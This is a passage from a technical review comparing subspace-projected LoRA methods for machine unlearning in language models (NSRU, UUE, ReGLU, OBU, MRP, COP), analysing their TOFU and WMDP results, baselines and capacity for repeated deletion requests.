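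The projector also raised forget quality from 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. For two samples of 200 questions, these p-values correspond to gaps of 0.995 and about 0.27 between the cumulative curves of truth ratios. Without the projector, the unlearned model's truth ratios barely overlapped with those of the retain-only model. The projector evidently made the update milder on forget text too, perhaps because forget and retain activations share large components and the projector removes these from both.

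Some of the benefit may therefore come from a weaker update, whatever its direction. Researchers could test this by training standard LoRA only until its gap also reached 0.27 and then comparing retained scores. Extraction strength cannot be used for this comparison because it is zero in both cases. Ju and colleagues do not report such a control.

Utility rose above the original model's 0.626 for all six choices of attention matrices that Ju and colleagues tried, ranging from 0.663 to 0.705. But higher utility did not consistently accompany higher retain ROUGE. Adapting only the query matrices gave one of the highest utilities, 0.704, and the lowest retain ROUGE, 0.920, so something other than better memory of the remaining authors raised utility.

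### Geometry without a retain loss

Removing the retain loss did far more damage than removing the projector. Retain ROUGE fell to 0.297 and utility fell to zero. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so a value of zero implies that at least one of them was practically zero. NSRU's projector does not limit the size of the update, and it could not preserve the model's abilities during 300 steps that included gradient ascent with no retain loss to counter it. Ju and colleagues did not test a version without both parts, so it is unclear how much the projector still helped once the retain loss was gone.

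UUE has no retain loss in its final objective, yet it preserves much more. When Phi-1.5B forgot 1% of TOFU, its utility fell only from 0.521 to 0.520 and its retain ROUGE from 0.929 to 0.923. The losses were greater with a larger forget set and a larger model. When Llama-2-7B forgot 5%, utility fell from 0.634 to 0.579 and retain ROUGE from 0.982 to 0.889. UUE-L scored similarly, at 0.587 and 0.884.

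The forgetting objective probably explains much of the contrast with NSRU. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of UUE that keeps the null-space projection, but its objective pushes activations away from the original answer without limit. With Phi-1.5B in the 5% setting, this version retained less than UUE (a retain-set ROUGE of 0.771, compared with 0.912) and also forgot less (a forget-set ROUGE of 0.606, compared with 0.397).

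A separate experiment supports this explanation. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses a projected adapter of the same form as NSRU's, but estimates the protected subspace from harmless questions that closely match the hazardous ones. The training objective contains only hazardous text and no retain loss. It is a capped version of gradient ascent:

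−c tanh(L/c)

where L is the ordinary next-token loss and c is a positive constant. Raising L lowers this objective, but it can never go below −c, so there is less and less to gain from further damage.

On two recent models of about four billion parameters, accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. Compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B. Ronchetti also tried a one-step edit without training, which removes the main directions of hazardous activations from the weights after excluding the protected subspace. This edit kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched questions. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell by 2.0 points to 39.1% on Gemma, and by 6.9 points to 31.5% on Granite-4.2-3B. Protecting a subspace and using a bounded objective can thus preserve closely matched abilities without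 a retain loss, but on some models this removes little of the hazardous knowledge.

### UUE's threshold and choice of layers

Wang and colleagues removed the projector from UUE and UUE-L on Phi-1.5B in the 1% setting by replacing it with the identity matrix. This left only the penalty on the update's size to protect retained knowledge. Both methods lost substantial utility and retain ROUGE, and their forget quality also fell. This is expected, because the objective reverses nearly the whole activation. Retained text shares many components with forget text, and without a projector the adapter reverses those components wherever they occur.

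Loosening the constraint gradually had a much smaller effect. The table shows results for the same model and setting at three eigenvalue thresholds γ. A higher threshold lets the update use more directions.

| γ | Forget quality | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.923 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.318 | 0.923 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.315 | 0.908 | 0.504 |

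The bound on leakage per unit of update is ten times looser in the last row than in the first, but utility is only 0.017 lower. The extra directions also add almost nothing to forgetting. In this setting, most of UUE's forgetting apparently comes from updates in directions with very little retain energy.

The choice of layers mattered more. Wang and colleagues moved the adapters from blocks 10–15 to blocks 1–6 and kept everything else the same, including the threshold. Retain ROUGE dropped to 0.672 and utility to 0.458. With the adapters in blocks 18–23, retain ROUGE and utility stayed high, at 0.920 and 0.517, but forget ROUGE was 0.655, about twice the score for blocks 10–15.

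Wang and colleagues suggest that changes in early blocks spread through all the later ones. This fits the layer-by-layer proof from continual learning, which applies only if each layer's output for retained text stays exactly the same. Another possible cause is that activations are smaller in the early blocks, so more of their eigenvalues fall below a fixed threshold and the projector protects fewer directions there. Reporting the number of protected directions in each block would help distinguish the two explanations.

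### ReGLU's two parts

Xiao and colleagues used WMDP to test RILA (which sets the adapter's starting directions) and the orthogonality penalty on Zephyr-7B. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower accuracy is better and 25% is chance. The original model scores 64.7% on biosecurity and 44.5% on cybersecurity.

| Loss | Added parts | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
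| Gradient difference | None | 58.0% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| | RILA | 54.0% | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| | Penalty | 44.6% | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| | Both (ReGLU) | 41.8% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Inverted hinge | None | 54.9% | 39.5% | 47.2% |
| | RILA | 51.2% | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| | Penalty | 54.0% | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| | Both (ReGLU) | 49.7% | 33.1% | 41.4% |

These figures measure forgetting, but they also reflect retained abilities because Xiao and colleagues considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability. From these, they reported the one that forgot most. A lower score therefore means that the method made the model forget more within that limit.

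By this standard, both RILA and the penalty help. With gradient difference, however, RILA accounts for most of the improvement on cybersecurity, while the penalty accounts for most of it on biosecurity. On cybersecurity, adding the penalty to RILA actually raised accuracy from 25.8% to 28.4%.

The averages don't show the strong synergy that Xiao and colleagues describe between RILA and the penalty. With gradient difference, RILA alone improves on standard LoRA by 7.8 points, the penalty alone by 7.3, and the two together by 12.6, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. With the inverted hinge loss, the separate gains are 3.2 and 2.2 points and the joint gain is 5.8, roughly their sum.

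The penalty has a surprisingly large effect on biosecurity, given that it seemed to remove only a little of the overlap between the adapter and the retained outputs on TOFU. Xiao and colleagues measured that overlap for Llama-2-7B, not for Zephyr-7B. The penalty may therefore work differently on WMDP, or it may help mainly by keeping B small.

### Forgetting within a utility budget

Xiao and colleagues also apply the 95% rule to their main comparisons, and they report no utility scores for individual methods. Their results therefore give only indirect support to the claim that ReGLU preserves abilities. Two methods that meet the rule may still differ by up to five per cent of the original utility.

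ReGLU forgot most in 13 of the 16 comparisons with standard LoRA, FILA and VILA, where each comparison is one combination of model, loss and forget set. With the inverted hinge loss, its average log forget quality across the three TOFU settings was −2.4 on Llama-2-7B, compared with −6.9 for FILA and −7.2 for VILA. With gradient difference, the averages were much closer, at −8.9 for ReGLU, −9.7 for FILA and −10.3 for VILA. FILA did better than ReGLU in the 5% setting with gradient difference, on both Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5B.

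The remaining exception is WMDP's cybersecurity set, where VILA reached 26.9% with gradient difference and ReGLU 28.4%. The set has roughly 2,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and the difference is too small to matter much. On biosecurity, ReGLU did clearly better, with 41.8% to VILA's 49.3%.

Standard LoRA, which starts from a random initialisation, is sometimes a stronger baseline than specialised initialisations such as FILA and VILA. With the inverted hinge loss, it reduced biosecurity accuracy to 54.9%, compared with 60.6% for FILA and 63.6% for VILA. ReGLU reduced it to 49.7%, which is 11 to 14 points lower than FILA and VILA but only about five points lower than standard LoRA.

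The way Xiao and colleagues chose checkpoints may have favoured ReGLU. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, they searched three learning rates, two values of the penalty weight λ and two of the balance β, or 12 combinations. Standard LoRA has neither λ nor β, so the same grid has only three settings for it. The best of 12 noisy results tends to look better than the best of three, even if the methods are equally good. The researchers also used the test scores to choose which checkpoint to report, so all the published scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

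On TOFU, even the ideal result of unlearning, the retain-only model, can fall below the 95% floor. For Llama-2-7B in the 5% setting, Wang and colleagues report that this model's utility is 0.561, or 89% of the original model's 0.634. UUE's 0.579 is also below the floor, although it is closer to the ideal than the original model's score is. Retraining without the forget set evidently shifts utility by several hundredths, so a difference of that size between two unlearning methods is weak evidence that one of them did more harm.

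### WMDP results on the same model

All three research groups tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP, as did the early version of the WMDP paper with its method, CUT. The table shows these results. The ReGLU figures are for its use with gradient difference.

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| ReGLU | 41.8% | 28.4% | Not reported | At least 95% of original |
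| NSRU | 27.3% | 27.7% | 57.7% | 56.5% (biosecurity), 57.5% (cybersecurity) |
| UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 60.8% | 49.3% |

Of the three newer approaches, NSRU best combines unlearning with retention. It reduces accuracy on hazardous questions almost to chance and loses about one point of MMLU or less. The loss is larger, though still small, on harmless subjects close to the hazardous domain. Ju and colleagues averaged scores on the nearest such MMLU subjects for each domain, such as college biology and genetics for biosecurity. That average fell from 64.9% to 63.9% after biosecurity unlearning, and from 55.3% to 52.3% after cybersecurity unlearning.

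CUT has no orthogonality constraint, yet its scores are nearly the same as NSRU's. It also keeps 97% of the model's original MMLU accuracy, which meets ReGLU's 95% requirement, and causes far more forgetting of biosecurity knowledge than ReGLU does. So orthogonal updates have not yet improved on the overall MMLU results that the WMDP project achieved with CUT in 2024. Any advantage would have to be in subjects such as virology and computer security, where CUT greatly reduced accuracy.

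UUE and UUE-L look much worse than the others in the last column, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues focus their MMLU score on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which are the most likely to lose accuracy. UUE-L removed about two thirds of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and about one third on these neighbouring subjects. The forgetting was therefore selective, but the loss on related subjects was still large. The closest figures for NSRU are the one- and three-point losses on its adjacent subjects, which are much smaller than UUE-L's 11.5 points, though the two subject lists may differ.

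Phi-1.5B lost less general ability. UUE reduced its average hazardous accuracy from 43.3% to 34.4%, while MMLU fell only from 43.9% to 41.6%. With UUE-L, hazardous accuracy was 35.5% and MMLU was 41.3%. This small model's scores were lower before unlearning, so they had less room to fall.

The experiments also seem to differ in whether biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge was removed from the same model. NSRU's scores for the two domains come with separate MMLU scores, which implies two unlearned models. Xiao and colleagues likewise list different best settings for each domain, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.7 for biosecurity and 3 × 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.5 for cybersecurity, so ReGLU's average of 35.1% does not describe any single model. Wang and colleagues give one MMLU score for both domains, so UUE apparently removed both from the same model, which is a harder task.

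The experiments also compared UUE with RMU on two larger models. On Yi-34B-Chat, UUE reduced biosecurity accuracy from 75.3% to 45.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 49.7% to 27.4%, while MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%. CUT reduced biosecurity accuracy further, to 30.9%, but MMLU fell by 3.9 points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after UUE was 31.6% on biosecurity and 22.9% on cybersecurity, and MMLU fell from 63.1% to 59.0%. This model's original scores, 47.2% on biosecurity and 70.8% on cybersecurity, appear to be swapped, since every other model in these comparisons does better on biosecurity.

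### Baselines that disagree

The papers report such different results for older methods that outperforming one of these baselines means little without that baseline's score. The table compares two sets of results on Zephyr-7B, with biosecurity accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy in each cell.

| Baseline | Ju and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 24.7% / 23.0% | 40.9% / 42.4% |
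| NPO | 24.7% / 23.3% | 48.2% / 44.0% |
| Gradient difference | 24.0% / 26.9% | 24.7% / 27.1% |

In the experiments by Ju and colleagues, RMU destroyed the model's general ability. RMU also scored 23.0% on the subjects adjacent to biosecurity, so the choice of MMLU subjects does not explain the difference from the other column. Such a collapse is not typical of this family of methods, since CUT, whose loss has the same two parts as RMU's, still scored 57.0% on MMLU.

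In the cybersecurity experiment, RMU and gradient ascent have the same scores as each other, to two decimal places, on the hazardous questions, MMLU and the adjacent subjects, probably because both models chose the same letter for every question. NSRU preserves more than such a model, but almost any method would if it were stopped earlier.

The same pattern appears on TOFU's 5% setting. RMU's utility is 0 in the experiments by Ju and colleagues and 0.539 on Llama-2-7B in those by Wang and colleagues. For NPO, the figures are 0.096 and 0.533. The base models differ, but they are similar in size, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain why RMU's utility falls to 0 in only one set of experiments.

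A better explanation is that a baseline's reported damage depends heavily on how strongly the experimenter trained it. Gradient difference ended near chance on both hazardous and general questions in both columns of the table. When Xiao and colleagues stopped it within the 95% budget, it still scored 58.0% on biosecurity. The loss was the same in each case, although Xiao and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter.

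The three groups chose settings differently. Ju and colleagues ran the baselines with recommended settings or the defaults of OpenUnlearning, a shared software package, but gave NSRU separate loss weights for each benchmark. Wang and colleagues tuned UUE by grid search and used published settings for the baselines where they existed. Xiao and colleagues searched settings for every method under the same utility requirement, so theirs is the fairest comparison, though it covers only LoRA methods.

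### Forget quality on one scale

None of the three papers reports results for another's method. Wang and colleagues cite ReGLU and mention that it uses the same benchmarks, but they did not run it. The methods can still be roughly compared on TOFU if all forget qualities are in base-10 logarithms, where higher is better and −1.3 is the conventional threshold.

| Method | Model | 1% setting | 5% setting |
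|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU, inverted hinge | Llama-2-7B | −0.7 | −5.4 |
| ReGLU, gradient difference | Llama-2-7B | −0.6 | −12.9 |
| UUE | Llama-2-7B | −1.6 | −7.4 |
| UUE-L | Llama-2-7B | −1.7 | −7.2 |
| ReGLU, inverted hinge | Phi-1.5B | −0.1 | −5.4 |
| ReGLU, gradient difference | Phi-1.5B | −0.8 | −9.9 |
| UUE | Phi-1.5B | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| UUE-L | Phi-1.5B | −1.4 | −7.0 |
| NSRU | Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested | −5.9 |

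ReGLU passes the threshold in every 1% run, and UUE does so narrowly on Phi-1.5B. No method comes close to it in the 5% setting. With the inverted hinge loss, ReGLU scores best on both shared models, but with gradient difference it falls behind UUE in the 5% setting. The choice of loss affects these results more than the choice between ReGLU and UUE.

The papers' set-ups differ, so a difference of one or two between methods from different papers may come from the evaluation. For the original Llama-2-7B in the 5% setting, Xiao and colleagues report a log p-value of −14.0, while Wang and colleagues' result corresponds to −15.5. The logarithm also magnifies small effects. By the large-sample formula, the gap between the truth-ratio curves is about 0.30 for UUE (−7.4) and 0.26 for ReGLU (−5.4). The gap is 0.41 for the original model and must be below 0.14 to pass the threshold.

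In the 10% setting, ReGLU with the inverted hinge loss scored −1.1 on Llama-2-7B, which passes the threshold, but only −7.7 on Phi-1.5B. With gradient difference, it scored −13.3 and −11.2 respectively. NSRU's p-value corresponds to −8.7, but the comparison is doubtful. For several failed baselines, Ju and colleagues report a p-value of 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ in both the 5% and the 10% setting. This is the smallest value the exact test can give for two samples of 200 (2 divided by the number of ways to choose 200 items from 400). With all 400 questions of the 10% setting, the minimum would be near 10⁻²³⁹. Their 10% scores therefore seem to use only 200 questions, which makes a high forget quality easier to reach.

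NPO has a better forget quality than NSRU in both settings, and in the 5% setting its p-value of 0.088 passes the threshold. But NPO lost about 85% of the model's utility, and its retain ROUGE was 0.231, compared with NSRU's 0.963. Some of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tried also achieved high forget quality while heavily damaging the model. NSRU leaves retained answers almost intact, but its truth ratios still differ clearly from those of the retain-only model.

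### Repeated runs, replications and model sizes

Xiao, Ju and Wang and their colleagues report single scores, without error bars or results from several random seeds. This matters less for NSRU's retained scores than for its forget quality. Retain ROUGE and utility stayed almost flat as Ju and colleagues varied the adapter rank from 8 to 128, which would be unlikely if they varied a lot between runs. Forget quality depended sharply on which attention matrices had adapters. With adapters on all four, it was about two million times the original model's value, but with any of the five smaller selections it was at most about 20 times that value. Each selection was run only once, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to chance.

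Repeated runs are feasible at this scale. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report means and standard deviations over five seeds for a LoRA method without subspace projection. BLADE stops unlearning a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, and raises the weight of the retain loss whenever retained performance gets worse than a set limit. It would be a useful comparison for the orthogonal methods because it relies on its training procedure and the adapter's low rank to protect retained knowledge. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared it with seven other methods, but not with ReGLU, NSRU or UUE.

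The ranking of methods changed with model size. On a composite score of utility and forgetting, BLADE beat its closest competitor in all three TOFU settings with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. With the three-billion-parameter version, the competitor was slightly ahead in two of the three.

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments on ReGLU, NSRU or UUE. Ronchetti's projected adapter comes closest to replicating NSRU, because it has the same algebraic form and preserved harmless abilities on different models. However, it is a different method, with a different loss and a protected subspace chosen for the task.

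Nearly all the evidence for the three methods comes from models released in 2023 or 2024 with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters (the smallest, Phi-1.5B, has 1.3 billion despite its name). The only larger model on which anyone measured both forgetting and retained ability is Yi-34B-Chat, in UUE's comparison with RMU. Xiao and colleagues timed RILA's initialisation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, but reported no unlearning results for it. Wider layers give an update more directions, but a larger model may also use more of them for retained knowledge, so the small-model results do not show whether the trade-off between forgetting and retention gets easier or harder with scale.

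## Which knowledge is protected, and what repeated requests do

An input-side projector protects the directions that a layer's activations occupied on the retain sample. Knowledge missing from the sample is protected only to the extent that it uses the same directions. Grammar and common vocabulary probably do, since almost any text involves them. A specialised subject may depend on directions in which the sample's activations had little energy, and the update can act on it along those directions as freely as on the forget set.

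### How much retain data is enough

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by shrinking the WikiText part of UUE's retain set, using Phi-1.5B and TOFU's 1% setting. Utility and retain ROUGE stayed stable under moderate cuts but fell once few samples remained, while forget ROUGE hardly changed. Loosening the eigenvalue threshold γ from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced utility slightly and did not improve forgetting.

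The two tests may partly measure the same thing. UUE's Gram matrix, as published, sums over tokens, so using a tenth of the text makes its eigenvalues about a tenth as large. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.05 on the full sample drops to about 0.005 and becomes editable, even though the smaller sample still contains it. Scaling γ with the number of tokens would separate this effect from a real loss of coverage.

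A smaller sample of WikiText still covers many subjects. The stable part of the curve shows that UUE needs few examples of common kinds of text, but it provides little evidence about a subject with no examples at all. The penalty on the size of the update is UUE's only safeguard in directions that the sample doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues weakened that penalty in the 5% setting, the model forgot more and lost more utility, which they attribute to directions that the retain sample constrains too little.

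### Harmless knowledge beside hazardous knowledge

General text is least likely to cover the harmless knowledge most at risk from unlearning. A vaccine researcher uses much the same vocabulary as someone trying to make a virus more transmissible, and an encyclopaedia sample contains little of it. UUE's WMDP results may be an example. Wang and colleagues' general description includes harmless academic texts in the WMDP retain set, but their account of the experiment names only WikiText. If they used WikiText alone, it is unsurprising that UUE-L lost 11.5 points on MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones.

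Ronchetti designed Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), the projected-adapter method mentioned earlier, for this case. Its retain data comes from ConceptGuard, a set of 2,595 pairs that match each hazardous question with a harmless one from the same field. For example, a question about exploiting a security flaw might be paired with one about checking the patch. OBU records the activations of every token in 2,076 of the harmless questions and protects the leading directions that together hold a chosen share of the activations' energy, usually 95%. The other 519 pairs are used for testing. The hazardous text, 800 passages on computer security from the WMDP project, is used only to compute the update and does not affect which directions are protected.

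OBU's projected LoRA puts rank-8 adapters on the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers and trains them for 100 steps with the capped gradient ascent described earlier. Ronchetti chose late layers partly because the harmless questions take up less of the input space there. With 100 of these questions, the protected directions made up 11.7% of the input dimensions in the first quarter of the layers and 8.0% in the last. Later layers should also better separate a question's intent from its vocabulary.

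His one-step edit without training, closed-form surgery, has the formula

W = W0 − W0 P_f (I − P)

where P projects onto the harmless subspace and P_f onto the main directions of the hazardous activations. For an input x, the edit first removes the harmless part of x, then keeps whatever lies in hazardous directions, and subtracts the layer's response to it.

The near-perfect scores on matched harmless questions, reported earlier, are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer is correct. All four test models scored at least 99.6% before unlearning, and Ronchetti lists no change in the score for an ordinary LoRA adapter without the projector. The test therefore can't show that the projector preserved anything.

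Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is more informative. The table gives the results for projected LoRA with the 95% threshold.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |

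Three of the models kept their general ability and nearly all their hazardous knowledge. Gemma and Qwen refused hazardous requests more often, but SmolLM3, which had almost never refused before, still answered over 99% of them. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model towards refusals it already tended to give.

Granite is the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge. It lost 77% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and 73% on MMLU, so the unlearning was barely selective. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless ConceptGuard questions. A subspace built from one narrow set of questions does not protect the rest of the model's knowledge, just as one built from a general sample does not protect the neighbouring subjects. An engineer could estimate the subspace from both kinds of text, as UUE does on TOFU, but this would use more directions.

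### What close protection costs

The closer protected text is to hazardous text, the less of the hazardous activation remains editable. Suppose a harmless question produces an activation h inside the protected subspace, and a similar hazardous question produces h + d. The projector I − P removes h, so the editable part is (I − P)d, which can't be longer than d. If the hazardous activation has length 10 and d has length 3, at most 9% of the activation's squared length is editable. The smallest update that achieves a given change is then at least 3.3 times as large as it would be without the projector, and its leakage onto imperfectly protected text can grow by the same factor.

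Ronchetti argues that enough free directions remain for updates. He measured activations at three depths in each of the four models. With 10 harmless questions, the directions holding 95% of the energy took up 4.0% of the dimensions on average, rising to 16.0% with 100 questions and 26.6% with 500. Protecting 99% of the energy with 500 questions took 59.0% of the dimensions.

But a count of free directions can be misleading because, with the 95% threshold, those directions together hold only 5% of the harmless energy, however many there are. If the energy of the hazardous activations is distributed in roughly the same way, only about 5% of it is editable. It would be more useful to measure the hazardous energy in the free directions. The 8.0% figure for the last layers also comes from 100 questions, while the projectors in the main experiments used 2,076 and so probably protected a larger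 share.

With closed-form surgery on Granite, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% and then 99% increased MMLU accuracy from 35.0% to 41.1% and 47.9%, but it also increased accuracy on the hazardous questions from 28.7% to 31.5% and 36.0%. At 99%, the edit lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the hazardous questions and by 4.5 points on MMLU.

### Subspaces that go out of date

Leakage in one layer can shift the next layer's input for retained text in directions that the next layer's projector doesn't protect, and the adapter there may amplify the error. For example, suppose that a layer's input for retained text is (1,0), so the projector protects the first coordinate. Slight leakage from an edit in an earlier layer then changes the input to (1,0.1). The projector removes the 1 and passes the 0.1 to the adapter. If the adapter has learned to multiply the second coordinate by 5 to disrupt forget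 text, it changes the output by 0.5, five times the change in the input.

None of the main methods corrects for this. NSRU and ReGLU keep their subspaces fixed throughout training, and OBU and UUE also estimate theirs once, on the original model. The correction would take fairly little extra work in UUE, which already collects the forget activations inside the loop that installs the adapters. An engineer could go through the edited blocks from lowest to highest and rerun the retain set before each one, which would take six or seven passes instead of one.

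Updating the projector is harder for NSRU because its adapters all train at the same time, so the inputs to later adapters shift at every step. Replacing the projector during training would also change what a partly trained adapter does, because the update BA(I − P) depends on P.

*Unmerge* (2026), which unlearns through task arithmetic (adding and subtracting differences between trained weights), has the same weakness. Its subspaces are computed from the unedited network, so they don't account for how edits in one layer change the inputs to the next. It limits the problem by editing only the last 8 to 18 layers, but doesn't test re-estimating the subspaces in sequence.

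Another option is to repair the drift after unlearning. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) measures how far a model's hidden representations have moved inside a fixed retain subspace, relative to the energy of the original representations. Some of this movement could be reduced without undoing the forgetting. But the measurement misses retained activations that move in directions outside the subspace, which a projector also fails to prevent.

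### Deleting directions request by request

Repeated deletion requests make drift worse, because each one starts from a model that the previous ones have already changed. Later requests can also partly undo earlier ones. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B unlearned three school subjects in turn with gradient ascent. Accuracy on biology, the first subject, fell from 64.0% to 36.3%, then rose to 41.1% after the model unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after physics. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions.

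Their method, Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP), deletes directions from the activations themselves. It places a matrix after the feed-forward part of selected layers, two by default, and builds the matrix for each request as follows:

1. Run the model on 200 retain examples and find perpendicular directions that span their hidden states.
2. Run it on the forget examples and subtract the part of each hidden state that lies in this retain span.
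3. Take the top principal components of what is left, by default two per request.
4. Combine these with the directions from earlier requests, using a QR decomposition to turn them all into perpendicular unit vectors. These are the rows of Q.
5. Multiply the layer's activations by I − QᵀQ, which deletes their components along every row of Q.

With the retain inputs (2,0,0) and (2,1,0) from the earlier example and the forget input (2,1,1), the second step leaves (0,0,1), which becomes the only row of Q. The matrix then turns the forget input into (2,1,0), which is the same as one of the retain inputs, so the later layers can no longer distinguish the two.

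In UUE's terms, the matrix is I + E, where E = −QᵀQ is the low-rank update. For a first request, E initially satisfies both the input-side and output-side constraints on the 200 retain examples, because the rows of Q determine both the input directions E acts on and the output directions it can change.

After the initialisation, MRP trains Q with gradient ascent on the forget set and an ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by 1.2. This training can break both constraints, because the printed algorithm has no step that keeps the rows perpendicular to the retain span or at length one. If a row shrinks to length 0.9, the matrix multiplies the component along it by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 instead of deleting it. The QR step restores the lengths when the next request arrives, so the rows trained for the last request are never corrected.

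Wu and colleagues tested four successive requests to forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, in turn, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. They rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and the original model is 1, then subtracted the average on the forgotten subjects from the average on two retained subjects, so ideal unlearning scores 1. The table includes O3, which trains a LoRA adapter for the deletions and uses a detector to decide which questions the adapter should apply to.

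| Method | After one request | After four requests | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.675 |
| NPO | 0.982 | 0.172 | 0.943 |
| RMU | 0.777 | 0.104 | 0.767 |
| O3 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MRP | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.988 |

These scores are means over three runs with random layers and request orders. The paper's text gives 0.812 and 0.888 for MRP's last two scores, but the conclusion is the same with either pair. NPO and RMU handle one request well but fail when requests arrive one after another, while MRP loses little performance. The orthogonal initialisation accounts for much of this. With random initialisation and more training, MRP scored only 0.655 after four requests.

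MRP also underwent a stricter coverage test than UUE. Wu and colleagues built the retain set from only one of the two retained subjects and tested the model on the other. After four requests, the score was 0.836 when the retain set contained only language science and 0.792 when it contained only social science. Accuracy on social science fell by less than five points even when the retain set contained none of it. Protection can thus extend to a subject missing from the retain set, at least when both subjects use multiple-choice questions in the same format.

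On WMDP, MRP scored 0.891 after three successive requests and 0.902 when it handled all three together. These scores aren't comparable with the WMDP scores of the other methods, because the model in this experiment was trained on WMDP questions, whereas Li and colleagues used papers and code as the forget set.

### Protecting earlier deletions

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which uses the projector to protect the activations of earlier forget sets rather than retained knowledge. This prevents later updates from restoring the deleted knowledge or pushing the model further along directions that earlier requests have already damaged.

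After each request, COP runs the updated model on the forget set. For each layer, it excludes the directions it has already stored and adds the leading remaining ones, up to 256, to a matrix V. During later requests, it replaces each gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ), including the gradient of the retain loss, which might otherwise bring back forgotten material. COP needs to keep only V, not the deleted data.

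The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after five requests, each to forget two TOFU authors. The original model's utility is 0.599 and its forget ROUGE is 0.83. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Objective | Utility alone | Utility with COP | Forget ROUGE alone | Forget ROUGE with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
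| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Training to refuse | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP raises utility with every objective, although it doesn't protect any retained directions. Some of the gain with gradient ascent comes from forgetting less. NPO and SimNPO give better evidence, because their utility rises while forgetting stays about the same. On the three-billion-parameter model, COP raised NPO's utility from 0.456 to 0.571, but forget ROUGE also rose, from 0.21 to 0.33. These results come from a single seed.

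Belieni and colleagues also prove conditions under which stored directions remain valid. If the only trainable parameters are weight matrices whose updates are projected, and every layer input of a forgotten example lies in the protected subspace, then later updates of any size leave the model's output for that example unchanged. The proof uses the layer-by-layer argument from continual learning, with forgotten text in place of old tasks.

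Their experiments don't meet these conditions because the stored directions leave out some of the energy, AdamW rescales each step after the projection, and training also changes parameters that have no projector. NSRU's design would solve the AdamW problem, since its projector is part of the adapter. An engineer could merge each finished adapter into the weights and start the next request with a new adapter and a larger protected subspace.

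### How many requests fit

Suppose a layer has d input directions, the retain set takes up r of them, and each request uses at most m more. The layer then has room for at least (d − r)/m requests. COP reserves no directions for the retain set and uses up to 256 per request. Most layers in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 inputs, so five requests can use up to 1,280 directions, or 62.5%, and eight can use them all. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, combining COP with NSRU's cap of 128 retained directions would guarantee room for 15 requests.

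More requests may fit if they resemble earlier ones, since each then adds fewer new directions. But if the new forget activations already lie in the protected subspace, the projected gradient is zero and the layer can't help to forget them. This limit did not seem to matter over five requests, where Belieni and colleagues found that a higher cap on stored directions improved utility and left extraction strength nearly constant. A lower cap leaves room for more requests, but protects each earlier deletion less completely.

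MRP uses two directions per request. With 200 directions set aside for the retain examples, a layer of width 4,096 would have room for 1,948 requests by the same count. The practical limit is probably much lower, because MRP deletes its directions for all text, including text that the 200 examples don't represent. After 500 requests, it would have removed 1,000 directions, almost a quarter of the layer's width. The experiments cover at most four requests and 16 directions, the latter in a test with four directions per request, so they don't show whether a model would still work after losing 1,000.

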